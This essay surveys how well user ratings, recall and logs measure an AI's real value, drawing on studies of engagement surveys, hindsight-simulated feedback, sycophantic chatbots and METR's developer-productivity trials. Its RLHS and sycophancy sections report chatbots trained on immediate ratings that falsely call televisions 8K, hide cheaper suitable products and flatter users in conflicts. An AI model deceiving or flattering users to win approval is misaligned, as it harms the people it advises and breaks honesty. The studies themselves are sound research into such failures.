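Bakhshi and colleagues take this as a point in favor of the question about returning, but it is equally a reason to doubt that return visits show value. If people came back because their time had been well spent, their opinion of how well they had spent it should help predict whether they came back. The result doesn't rule out a connection over months, since one video is a small part of anyone's day and the model already had a lot of information. But a company that chooses its survey question by how well the answers predict retention will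 tend to choose a question about retention.

In a 14-day A/B test, ranking partly by predicted answers to the question about returning increased sessions per user by only 0.03%, but it reduced reported content by about 1.4% and "not interested" clicks by about 2.6%. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only the short term.

These field tests seem to contradict Khambatta and colleagues, who found that serving people's ideal preferences reduced clicks. On Facebook, engagement and survey ratings rose together. The wording of the survey questions probably explains part of the difference. A celebrity scandal may match someone's interests very well, satisfy her and bring her back tomorrow, and none of the platforms asked whether she would ideally be watching something else. Companies also have little reason to launch, or write papers about, a survey question if using its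 answers would reduce engagement. The published successes are therefore weak evidence of how often users' considered wishes and a platform's interests coincide.

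## Advice rated before and after its consequences are known

The social media surveys asked people about a video within seconds of watching it. Advice is harder to judge that quickly, because most of its effects come after someone acts on it. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained some chatbots on judgments made straight after a conversation and others on judgments made once the evaluator knew how the advice had turned out. A language model simulated those outcomes. The main measure was a formula that scored each purchase by its price and whether it met the buyer's requirement.

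### Foresight and hindsight

A user who rates advice at the end of a conversation has to guess what will come of it. Liang and colleagues call the value she expects the foresight value. Write s for the facts, such as whether a television has the resolution she needs, and z for her state of mind after the conversation. U(s, z) is the utility she ends up with, which depends on the facts and on what she decides to do. Then

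foresight value = average of U(s, z), weighting each s by her own beliefs, b(s | z)

hindsight value = average of U(s, z), weighting each s by P(s), which ignores what the chatbot told her

Her beliefs matter in both formulas because they influence what she buys. In the foresight formula, they also set the probability of each outcome, so a chatbot can raise the foresight value by convincing her that a television is better than it is. The same lie raises the hindsight value only if it happens to lead her to a better purchase.

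The facts in the second formula can come from real events or from a simulation. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation removes the chatbot's incentive to mislead, as long as the model running the simulation isn't given the chatbot's claims. The chatbot then can't improve the simulated outcome by describing the product more favorably.

They also prove that a long enough look ahead is nearly as good as seeing everything. Suppose utility adds up rewards over time, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before. An evaluator who sees N steps can then misjudge the difference between two pieces of advice by at most

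γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. The proof assumes the evaluator sees those steps accurately, so it doesn't cover a faulty simulation or a harm the user never notices.

### A television that nobody sells

In one of the paper's examples, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on sale has it. The chatbot can see the specifications but she can't. The version trained on immediate judgments told her that two of the televisions were 8K, while the version trained with hindsight told her that none was.

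Liang and colleagues define the true utility of a shopping trip as

- 0 if she buys nothing
- −1 if she buys something that lacks what she needs
- the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid, if she buys something suitable

Suppose the false assurance leaves her 90% sure that one of the televisions is 8K, and she thinks it is the cheapest 8K model. She then expects buying it to be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If she is told the truth, she goes home with nothing, which is worth 0. If we use these values as rewards, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 69% chance that she prefers the chatbot that misled her. Once the television arrives and she sees that it isn't 8K, the purchase is worth −1, and the chance falls to 27%.

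The rule also rewards finding a good price. In another example, two of the televisions were 8K, one at $1,438 and one at $1,860. Buying the first scores 1, and buying the second scores 1,438 / 1,860, or 0.77. The chatbot trained on immediate judgments recommended a third television, at $1,010, and described it as 8K although its specifications didn't list a resolution.

### Higher ratings and worse purchases

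The experiments covered shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. In each setting, customers chose among three options and had to ask the chatbot about their features. The chatbots were two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and judged the service. For each setting, Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons, in which the larger model read conversations with two shops' chatbots and picked the more satisfying one.

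With immediate feedback, the judge saw only the conversations. With partial hindsight, it was also told whether the product the customer bought met her requirement. With what Liang and colleagues call oracle hindsight, it had all the outcome information.

The table gives the shopping results for Llama-2-7B. Both scales run from −1 to 1.

| Training method | Judgments used | Average rating | Average true utility |
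|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Direct preference optimization | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Direct preference optimization | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

A rating of 0.97 corresponds to about 4.9 out of 5, and 0.41 to about 3.8. As training on immediate judgments continued, ratings rose while utility fell, so a shop that looked only at its ratings would have kept the worse chatbot. Unsuitable purchases score no lower than −1 and every other result scores at least 0, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something unsuitable.

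Under the rating instructions, the judge had to give misleading information the lowest score and accurate information the highest. That didn't prevent the problem, because a judge who can't see the specifications can't tell accurate information from misleading information.

Restaurant recommendations and course advice showed the same pattern. The shopping chatbots' scores on unrelated tests of truthfulness also varied somewhat with the kind of training. On one set of tests for made-up information, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after training on immediate judgments and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

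### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, 100 per version. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and asked the chatbot about the products. After deciding whether to buy one, they rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

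| Outcome | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (returned the product) | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings are the most useful result for a developer. Real people gave nearly the same first ratings to a chatbot that usually led buyers to something they returned and to one that usually didn't. First ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility among people who used the chatbot trained on immediate judgments, but they did among people who used the other chatbot, so immediate ratings may be more informative when a chatbot is honest.

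The second ratings deserve less weight. Participants never received a television, and the whole session took a median of about five minutes, so they could not learn from using what they bought. They earned $1.10 whatever they chose. Someone who has just read that a product fails the requirement she was given will naturally return it and lower her rating. That rating is based on more information than her first, but it is much less considered than the judgment of someone who has spent $1,400 of her own money.

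### What the simulation assumes

Nearly all the training evidence relies on a simulated judge in place of people. Liang and colleagues compared the AI's judgments with those of 30 people in each of ten shopping scenarios, and the AI agreed with the majority in all ten. But that result is compatible with a true agreement rate of around 70%, and matching a majority doesn't show that the AI can predict what an individual customer will think.

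The utility rule also makes judgments that a customer might not share. A chatbot that talked everyone out of buying would score 0 and beat the ones trained on immediate feedback, even if suitable televisions were available. If returns are free, −1 seems harsh for a mistake when the customer only has to send the product back. A customer who asked for 8K but was happy with 4K counts as badly served. Changing these scores could change whether the average is above or below zero. The ranking of the two chatbots is less likely to change, since people in the human study returned fewer products when they used the one trained with hindsight.

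Partial hindsight still leaves some incentives to mislead. In one failure the paper reports, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one at $950 and one at $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight told her that only the $950 model had them, and she bought it. Her utility was 770 / 950, or 0.81, but the judge learned only that the dishwasher met her requirement. She had overpaid by $180 and, as far as she knew, had no reason to complain. Oracle hindsight could expose the overpayment, but a real customer rarely learns everything about the products she didn't buy.

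Simulating outcomes is also much easier for televisions than for most advice. A television either has 8K resolution or doesn't, but a model has to predict how a landlord will react to a letter. If it overestimates how often landlords give in, a chatbot trained on its predictions may learn to write overly aggressive letters. The formal argument would still hold, because the chatbot wouldn't gain by misinforming the tenant, but she would get bad advice. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large model that simulated outcomes with the small one they were training, the average utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. This result is encouraging for shopping advice but is little evidence of how well a model would predict landlords' reactions.

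### Chatbots that take the user's side

People who ask for advice about a quarrel may want to hear that they were right. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a chatbot tells them so. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past over eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

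On seven-point scales, users of the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and about 0.5 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of its answers about 0.5 points higher and their likelihood of using it again about 0.6 points higher. In two further experiments, another 1,605 people imagined themselves in quarrels as the person Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and the results were in the same direction.

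Cheng and colleagues took all these measurements right after the exchange. They measured whether participants intended to repair the relationship and whether they approved of the chatbot, but not whether they later apologized or still approved of the chatbot after talking to the other person. It was also unclear who was at fault in the real conflicts. Some participants may have been right, and if so, the disapproving chatbot served them worse. The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so they can't show how much of the difference came from endorsement and how much from disapproval.

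Participants often described the endorsing chatbot as objective or fair. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three other experiments in which people saw flattering chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Asking users to rate objectivity instead of satisfaction may therefore reward the same flattery.

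Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, added a neutral chatbot and followed people for longer. Participants discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot in 12 sessions over three weeks, while a control group used no chatbot. The topics involved questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because unconditional support is most likely to do harm in such cases.

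Participants rated the chatbot after each session. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood than those who used the neutral one, found the conversation more helpful and were more inclined to follow the advice. Their sense of being understood increased over the three weeks. However, they reported slightly less satisfaction with their real social interactions than the neutral group did (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7), although they spent as much time with other people.

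That difference is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had planned the measure as exploratory. If the difference is real, it shows a weakness of delayed ratings too. They would reflect the effect only if a user noticed that she enjoys her friends' company a little less and connected this to a chatbot she likes. Comparing groups can reveal such an effect even when no participant could report it.

In a separate experiment, 500 people briefly tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say theirs gave the most useful advice. A developer who asks people which chatbot they would keep talking to is therefore measuring something other than the quality of the advice.

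### Limits to the liking for flattery

Other experiments suggest that people don't want ever more flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people economic decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and then some discussed the decision with either an ordinary chatbot or an especially sycophantic one. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning than if it didn't. The sycophantic chatbot was 59 points more likely to do so.

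Users rated the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. Despite its bias, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a correct answer and, on average, moved people away from their initial leaning. So a somewhat flattering adviser can still be better than none. Users gave these ratings right after each decision, and the tasks may have made them care more about information than they would after a quarrel.

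*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) helps reconcile the results by comparing four versions of one model: an ordinary chatbot, one told to put accuracy before agreement, and two told to be sycophantic to different degrees. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accurate version was right 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the most sycophantic one 9%. In discussions and writing tasks with about 400 people, participants found the accurate version less respectful and satisfying than the other three, but they rated neither sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one.

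Ordinary chatbots may already flatter about as much as people like. If so, a developer comparing today's model with a more flattering one would find little demand for the change and might wrongly conclude that users are indifferent to flattery. Comparing today's model with a more candid one would show that users prefer some flattery.

Naveed and Fain's study doesn't show that the accurate version served its users better, though. An AI graded the users' final emails and found no significant difference in quality among the four versions. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a moderate difference, or resisting false claims about general knowledge may not help much with an email about noisy neighbors.

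### Waiting for real consequences

Developers can sometimes collect real outcomes instead of simulating them. A shop could check a few weeks after each conversation whether the customer returned the product. Cursor usually gets feedback on its coding agent within an hour, while the tenant's landlord might take a week to reply. For advice about retirement saving, the wait could be decades, and the developer will have replaced the chatbot many times by then.

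Some consequences never become known, however long the developer waits. Someone who takes a chatbot's advice not to apologize won't find out how the apology would have gone. A customer who leaves because the chatbot wrongly told her that nothing suits her may never find out it was wrong. In the shopping study, people who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating.

People also drop out before they can give delayed feedback. Ibrahim and colleagues paid participants by the hour and added a $10 bonus for finishing, yet 15.7% of those with a chatbot did not complete all 12 sessions. If 60% of those who remain in such a study stand by the advice, the true figure could range from 51%, if everyone who left would have rejected it, to 66%, if everyone who left would have endorsed it. A company that asks unpaid users might hear from only 30% of them, and the same calculation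 would then give a range of 18% to 88%.

As with thumbs-up data, a comparison between two versions of a chatbot is reliable only if similar people drop out of both groups. Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant difference in dropout between their conditions, but even at equal rates, people might leave one version because they regret its advice and the other because they are bored.

Outcomes also depend on things other than the advice. A customer who buys a television can see whether the chatbot misled him about its resolution, but whether the tenant recovers her deposit depends on her landlord as well as on the letter. Suppose a good letter recovers the deposit 60% of the time and a mediocre one 50%. A developer would need to assign about 390 tenants at random to each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A large company could easily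 do that and learn which version works better, but one tenant's success or failure would still be a poor label for her particular letter.

Users can misjudge the cause even when they notice that something went wrong. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) studied novices who solved technical problems with chatbots that differed in sycophancy. The novices' ratings of helpfulness and reliability largely did not reflect the effect of the sycophancy. In interviews, many said they had noticed a difference but attributed it to how they had worded their questions. One participant wrongly rejected a chatbot's explanation that the problem was overfitting, which means that a model has learned its training examples too closely to do well on new ones, and gave the chatbot a low score for reliability.

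## Recalled use, diaries and device records

Users who rate a chatbot's advice a month later have to remember what it told them and what they did about it. To estimate how much time it saved them, they also have to imagine how the month would have gone without it. Researchers have checked answers like these against phone logs, wearable cameras and timed experiments, and have often found large errors. But inaccurate memories can still be useful to developers, because people base later choices on what they remember.

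### Phone use from memory

Surveys often ask people how much they use their phones or social media. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined studies that collected both people's estimates of their own use and logs of that use. Across 66 comparisons with about 52,000 participants, the correlation between estimated and logged use was 0.38. If both measures followed bell curves, then for two people picked at random, the one who reported more use would also have logged more about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

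Even a high correlation wouldn't prove the estimates accurate. If everyone reported exactly double their real use, the correlation would be 1. Parry and colleagues therefore also compared average estimates with average logged use in 49 cases. The two averages were within 5% of each other in only three cases, while the estimates were too high in 23 and too low in 23.

These are group averages, so you can't tell from them how many individuals were accurate. A group's average can be right even if half its members guess far too high and half far too low. Across all 49 cases, people reported 21% more use than their logs showed, but the 95% interval runs from 6% less to 54% more, so researchers can't correct self-reports by subtracting a standard amount.

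Phone use is hard to remember because much of it happens while people are doing something else. They check a message while cooking or scroll with the television on, and few of these moments stand out later. Parry and colleagues describe self-reports of this use as a measure of what people believe they do.

These errors do not appear to be random, which makes them more harmful. Several studies have found that accuracy depends on how much someone uses media, and one found that it depends on the person's well-being. If unhappy people overestimate their phone use, a survey will find a link between phone use and unhappiness even when device logs show none.

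Logs have faults too. Some count an app running in the background as active use, and many miss what people do on other devices. Parry and colleagues still recommend logs in almost all cases, which seems right when the question is how much time someone spent. An AI company's logs show how often our tenant opened its chatbot, but they miss the evening when she put the same question to a competitor's, so the company may still need to ask her how much she relies on AI overall.

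Parry and colleagues found an even weaker correlation, 0.25, between logged use and questionnaires about problematic use. They warn researchers against using these questionnaires to measure time spent. But the weak correlation doesn't show that people are wrong about having a problem, since someone may use a phone for an hour a day and feel unable to stop, or use it for six hours at work and be content.

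### A diary and a camera on the same day

People filling in a time-use diary write down what they were doing at each point in a single day, so they don't have to add up dozens of half-remembered episodes, as they would to answer a question about a typical week. Harms, Gershuny and colleagues (2019) tested such a diary in *A validation study of the Eurostat harmonised European time use study (HETUS)*. They recruited 148 adults in Oxfordshire, England, who described one day in ten-minute slots. During that day, participants also wore a camera that took a picture every 20 to 30 seconds and a wristband that measured movement. Of these participants, 131 returned both a usable diary and usable pictures.

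Average daily totals from the diaries and the pictures differed by less than 10% for eight of ten broad activities, including paid work, travel and sleep. Physical activity differed by 18%, which could be due to chance. The main difference was in eating, which averaged 72 minutes a day in the diaries and 54 in the pictures.

That disagreement is mostly about what counts as a meal. Someone who reads the news and talks to her family over breakfast writes "breakfast" in her diary, but a researcher going through her pictures sees several short spells of eating with reading and talking in between. Counting every spell that involved any eating or drinking raises the camera total to 115 minutes.

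Agreement was lower for individual ten-minute slots, 75% of which had the same broad activity in both records. Sleep probably inflates that figure, since people took the camera off at night and the two records were unlikely to differ then. If sleep filled 48 of the day's 144 slots and always matched, 60 of the other 96 slots matched, or about 62%.

The averages can be accurate despite this because many of the errors cancel out. One person records a start time for watching television that is ten minutes too early, and another records one that is ten minutes too late. Diaries are therefore good enough for estimating how a population spends its time, but less so for describing one person. Some diarists reported daily totals that were closer to a stranger's camera record than to their own.

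The camera record was also incomplete. The camera recorded no sound and wasn't waterproof, and hair or clothing sometimes blocked the lens. People covered it or turned it off to shower, see a doctor or read confidential documents. To fill the gaps, the researchers went through the pictures with each participant within four days and noted what they said. The record therefore relies partly on self-report, and some of its agreement with the diary may come from the same person describing the same day twice.

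The wristband provides a more independent check. The activities in the diaries explained 41% of the variation in movement between slots, the activities in the camera record explained 44%, and the two together explained 45%. The camera record therefore added little to what the diaries already showed about people's movement.

These results may be better than most diaries would achieve, because about 72% of the participants had been to university, compared with 28% of the British population, and people who know a camera is running may write more carefully. Still, the diary is a clear improvement on recall. Harms and colleagues report that questionnaires asking people to remember their exercise produce about double the real amount.

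A developer could use a similar diary to find out when people turn to AI and what they do with the answers. Ten-minute slots would be too long, since Harms and colleagues note that they can miss brief activities such as checking a text message. A diary with one entry per conversation would miss less, but heavy users would soon tire of filling it in.

### How much time AI saves

Software developers made a larger and more surprising error when they judged their own work. In a trial in early 2025, METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, randomly decided whether 16 experienced open-source developers could use AI on each of 246 tasks they had listed from their own projects. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Dubach (2026) notes that the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster. At those rates, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would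 take about 119 minutes with it, but the developers would think it had taken about 80.

The trial compared the developers' beliefs with their own working times, so a difference between samples can't explain the gap. The 19% is an average over many tasks, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, and no developer did the same task both with and without AI. But even at the low end of that interval, the developers would have been wrong about the direction of the effect.

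The developers' mistake in judging how much time AI saved was different from forgetting how long a task took, because they also had to estimate how long it would have taken without AI, which no log records. When tasks are randomly assigned to be done with or without AI, researchers can use those done without AI to estimate how long similar tasks would have taken without it.

AI tools have improved a great deal since that trial. METR began a second one in August 2025, but its results are much harder to interpret.

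| Developers | Effect of AI on time per task | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the same developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

By then many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part in the study, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If she holds back two of the tasks that AI speeds up, the average saving in the study falls from 25% to 19%.

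METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged more people from taking part. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and that the second trial probably underestimates the speedup.

Developers may be better at choosing tasks for AI than at estimating its overall effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% for all tasks. That gap is small relative to the uncertainty in METR's own estimates.

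METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said the value of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. Both answers could be right. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in one hour instead of three, but the dashboard might add little to the project.

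METR had no measurements of these people's work, so it checked whether their answers were consistent. Most were, at least roughly, but consistent answers can all be wrong in the same direction. Seven people said in at least two answers that AI had made their work ten or more times as valuable. METR could find public results for only two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the 2025 trial, or they may have overcorrected.

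Looking back, respondents said that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when it was slowing down developers in METR's first trial. They may still have remembered correctly, because they were different people from those in the trial and were asked about value instead of time. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the respondents were also self-selected.

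Records of AI use aren't enough to measure time saved, because someone still has to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), records of seven employees' work with a coding agent implied that it had sped up the tasks they used it for by 1.5 to 13 times. The analyst believed that the true gain in productivity was much smaller. Epoch AI, a research group, had language models estimate how long the code contributed to an OpenAI project would have taken an unaided engineer. It treats the results as an upper bound on time saved, partly because engineers without AI would have built less.

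### Professionals' accounts of working with AI

In December 2025, Anthropic introduced Anthropic Interviewer, a tool that uses Claude to conduct 10- to 15-minute interviews, and tried it on 1,250 professionals (Anthropic, 2025). Of these, 65% described AI's main role in their work as augmentation, meaning that it worked with them on a task, and 35% as automation, meaning that it did the task for them. In Anthropic's data on Claude conversations, 47% of tasks were classed as augmentation and 49% as automation. The difference is usually taken to mean that professionals think they collaborate with AI more than they do.

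But Anthropic recruited the professionals through crowdwork platforms, while the usage data came from Claude users in general, so it was not comparing the same people. The professionals may also have used other companies' chatbots for some of their work.

The two sets of percentages also measure different things, because the first counts people and the second counts tasks. Suppose that 65 out of 100 people collaborate with AI on 60% of their tasks, the other 35 collaborate on 23% of theirs, and everyone does the same number of tasks. If all 100 describe AI's main role correctly, 65% will say augmentation. Yet only 47% of all their tasks will involve it, since

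0.65 × 60% + 0.35 × 23% = 47%

The result could therefore occur even if everyone told the truth, but it could also reflect considerable wishful thinking. Many of the creative professionals admitted that AI sometimes made creative decisions for them, although all 125 had said that they wanted to stay in control. In the general sample, 69% mentioned a social stigma around using AI at work, which gives people a reason to play down how much they delegate.

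The usage data could also be misleading. If a teacher asks Claude for a lesson plan, copies it and spends an hour rewriting it, the conversation looks like automation, but she might reasonably call it collaboration. Anthropic mentions this possibility.

A fair test would ask people how they use Claude and then compare their answers with their own conversations. For a June 2026 report on how people use Claude at work, Anthropic (2026) matched about 9,700 users' survey answers to a sample of 5 to 20 sessions from each user. The report covers what these users expected from AI and how much of their work they thought it could do, but not whether they described their own use accurately. Adding one question about their use to that survey would largely resolve what the 2025 interviews left open.

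### Enjoyment during a trip and afterwards

How much someone enjoyed an experience is harder to check because no device records it. The closest thing to a log is experience sampling, in which people answer a few questions whenever a phone or other device prompts them, usually at random times. This leaves them little to remember but keeps interrupting what they are doing. They are also likely to miss prompts while driving, swimming or absorbed in a conversation, and those moments may differ from the ones they report.

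The day reconstruction method, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues introduced in 2004, avoids interrupting people during the day. People divide the previous day into episodes, note what they were doing and who was with them, and rate how they felt in each episode. This takes one long sitting. Going through the day in order helps people remember it, but they still have to recall their feelings a day later. An AI developer could use either approach, by asking for a rating during randomly chosen conversations or by asking users the next day to go through each conversation they had.

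Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues (2003) used experience sampling in *What to Do on Spring Break?* to find out which feelings predict whether people want to repeat a vacation. They followed 41 students for about eight weeks. The students predicted their enjoyment and emotions two weeks before the trip and again just before it. During the trip, a handheld computer prompted them seven times a day to answer 13 questions. A few days after returning, and again about four weeks after the break, they reported what they remembered.

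The average trip lasted eight days, which comes to 56 prompts and 728 questions per student. Two devices failed, and one student forgot to take his to London.

About five weeks after the break, the students said how much they would like to take the same trip again, knowing what they now knew, and this answer served as the benchmark. It is a stated wish, since nobody checked where the students went the following year. But it comes fairly close to reflective endorsement, because they had experienced the trip and had several weeks to think about it.

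On average, vacationers studied by Wirtz and colleagues expected and remembered a better vacation than they reported while it was happening. They also expected and remembered more unpleasant emotion. The researchers suggest that people think of a vacation's notable events and leave out the uneventful hours in between, so both the good and the bad seem more intense.

Remembered enjoyment was the best predictor of wanting to go again. Enjoyment reported during the trip also correlated with that wish, but had no clear effect of its own once the researchers took memory into account. For example, suppose enjoyment during the trip has a correlation of 0.6 with memory, and memory has a correlation of 0.7 with the wish to return. If the trip affects the wish only through memory, then the correlation between enjoyment during the trip and the wish to return should be

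0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42

If two students remembered their trips equally fondly, the one who had been happier during the trip should be no more eager to go back than the other.

The simplest explanation is that people can base their decisions only on what they remember. A student who has forgotten two hours in an airport won't count them against the next trip. Her memory is a poor record of the average hour, but she bases her decision on it.

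The timing and similarity of the questions could also explain the result. The students gave their final memory report only about a week before they said whether they wanted to go again, and both answers were overall verdicts on the trip, so someone in a nostalgic mood that month might have given high answers to both. With 41 people, the study could also have missed a modest direct effect of enjoyment during the trip. However, the reports on handheld computers had one statistical advantage, because an average of dozens of reports is more reliable than a single questionnaire.

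Wirtz and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people put a hand in painfully cold water. Participants preferred to repeat the trial they remembered as less painful, although their reports at the time suggested it had been worse. They kept that preference even after the researchers explained the difference.

This leads some psychologists to worry about choices based on memory. Schwarz and Xu (2011), in *Why don't we learn from poor choices?*, argue that people's expectations, choices and memories tend to agree, which makes it hard to learn from experience. If a student expects a wonderful trip, remembers it as wonderful and books another, nothing prompts her to notice that she was bored for most of it. The students' expectations did appear to shape their memories directly, apart from how the trip had gone.

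Others see value in the memory itself. In an article on vacations from the Association for Psychological Science, a researcher suggests that people may travel partly because anticipation and recollection last longer than the event. Years of fond memories could make eight mixed days worthwhile. If so, a student isn't necessarily wrong to rely on her memory, and an average of her feelings during the trip leaves out part of what she gained.

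*Predicted and Remembered Emotion*, a later review by Levine, reports that people remember how intense an emotion was more accurately than how they felt overall. They may overestimate or underestimate past emotion, depending on how their attention to the event and their view of it change. A developer who asks users how they felt about a chatbot last month therefore can't use a fixed correction to work out how they felt at the time.

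### Facts, feelings and worth

A record that covers all of an activity is usually better than memory for measuring how often or how long someone did it, and a diary is a reasonable substitute when no such record exists. To measure how much difference AI made, a developer needs a comparison with people or tasks that didn't have it, even with a perfect log.

Logs and experiments can't establish whether the help was worth having. If the tenant says she is glad she used the chatbot, a log showing that she spent 40 minutes on a letter she remembers writing in 10 doesn't prove her wrong, because she may have valued feeling less alone with the problem. The developers who turned down METR's second trial gave up paid work on their own projects rather than do half of it without AI. That is good evidence that they liked working with AI, even if the tools saved them no time.

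But people often base judgments of worth on mistaken beliefs. A programmer who recommends an AI tool because she thinks it makes her 20% faster might change her mind if she learned that it made her 19% slower. She might also keep using it because the work is less tiring. A company could find out by showing her the measured times and asking again, much as Liang and colleagues asked shoppers for a second rating. Her second answer would be closer to reflective endorsement, though her first would better predict what she will do if nobody shows her the times.

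Training on remembered enjoyment could also reward a chatbot for the wrong behavior. Wirtz and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people's memory of an experience depends mainly on its most intense moment and its end, and hardly at all on how long it lasted. A chatbot trained on ratings given the next day might therefore learn to end a frustrating hour with a few warm words, which could worsen the overuse of goodbyes seen in Meta's chatbot. Ratings collected at random points in the conversation would be harder to influence in this way, but they would be a poorer guide to whether the user wants to come back.

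## Photographs and logs as prompts in interviews

A chatbot log includes conversations that the user has forgotten, but only the user can say which ones she is glad she had. Consumer ethnographers, who study how people buy and use things in daily life, have long combined observation with self-report by recording what someone does, showing her the record, and asking her what it meant. Several research groups have recently interviewed people about their own chatbot logs in much the same way. A developer could turn such interviews into training data, though the study that has come closest to this so far did not train a model.

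### Photographs of dinner

*Photography and Photo-Elicitation after Colonialism* credits the anthropologist John Collier with first describing photo elicitation, in 1957. Collier compared interviews with and without photographs. People looking at photographs gave precise, detailed answers about what was in them, though not necessarily more accurate ones. Interviews without photographs rambled more and depended on the speaker's mood.

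Heisley and Levy (1991), in *Autodriving*, had families discuss photographs of their own meals. They called the method autodriving because people drive the interview by reacting to the sight and sound of their own behavior. The researcher photographs the family at dinner and records the sound, then brings back the photographs and recordings for the family to comment on. If the researcher also records that conversation, the family can comment in a second round on both the dinner and its earlier explanations.

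Showing people photographs of themselves in interviews was partly meant to address a familiar weakness of observation, that people behave differently when someone is watching. A father who sees himself serving salad can point out that the family doesn't usually have salad. Heisley and Levy describe the result as a negotiated interpretation, which the researcher and the family reach together. This works well for understanding family dinners, but it complicates using the interpretation as a training label, because part of it comes from the interviewer.

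Photographs also prompt people to mention things they otherwise wouldn't. In *Selfie stick accounts*, a later study of family dinners, pictures taken with a phone on a stick revealed aspects of the meal that nobody had recalled, and encouraged more reflection. But a picture doesn't determine what people talk about. The viewers in *Photography and Photo-Elicitation after Colonialism* admired the composition of the photographs and showed little interest in them as historical evidence. A user who sees an old chat might likewise complain about its bullet points when the developer wants to know whether the advice was good.

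### Gaps between words and deeds

Mental Floss' *7 Overlooked Thanksgiving Rituals* summarizes a 1991 study in which Melanie Wallendorf and Eric Arnould interviewed people in depth about Thanksgiving. They also had 100 students take detailed field notes and photographs at their own celebrations. The notes contained common events that people rarely mentioned in the interviews, such as giving job advice, forgetting an ingredient and telling stories of past Thanksgiving disasters.

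People had little reason to hide any of this. They probably didn't think of forgetting an ingredient as part of the holiday, even though it happened in many homes. Another of these events was making store-bought food one's own. A family might add a topping to a bought pie, serve it on the good china and call it homemade. A survey researcher might record "homemade" as a wrong answer, but a company that sells pies would learn more by asking the family what makes a pie homemade. In 1994, Arnould and Wallendorf explained to marketers how to build an interpretation from both conflicts like this one and agreements between sources.

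The Tucson Garbage Project compared what people said with what they threw away. Its director, William Rathje, collected garbage from several census tracts where other researchers had already interviewed residents. Podolefsky reports in *From Tikal to Tucson* that the three tracts with the lowest reported rates of beer drinking threw away the most beer cans per household.

Podolefsky concludes that people drink more beer than they admit, which is probably true, but the comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. It matches interviews to garbage by neighborhood, not by household, and the share of households that drink beer is different from the amount they drink. Suppose 20 of 100 households in one tract drink beer and each discards 15 cans a week, while 60 of 100 in another tract each discard 4. The first tract has fewer households that drink beer but discards more cans, 300 compared with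 240, even if everyone told the truth.

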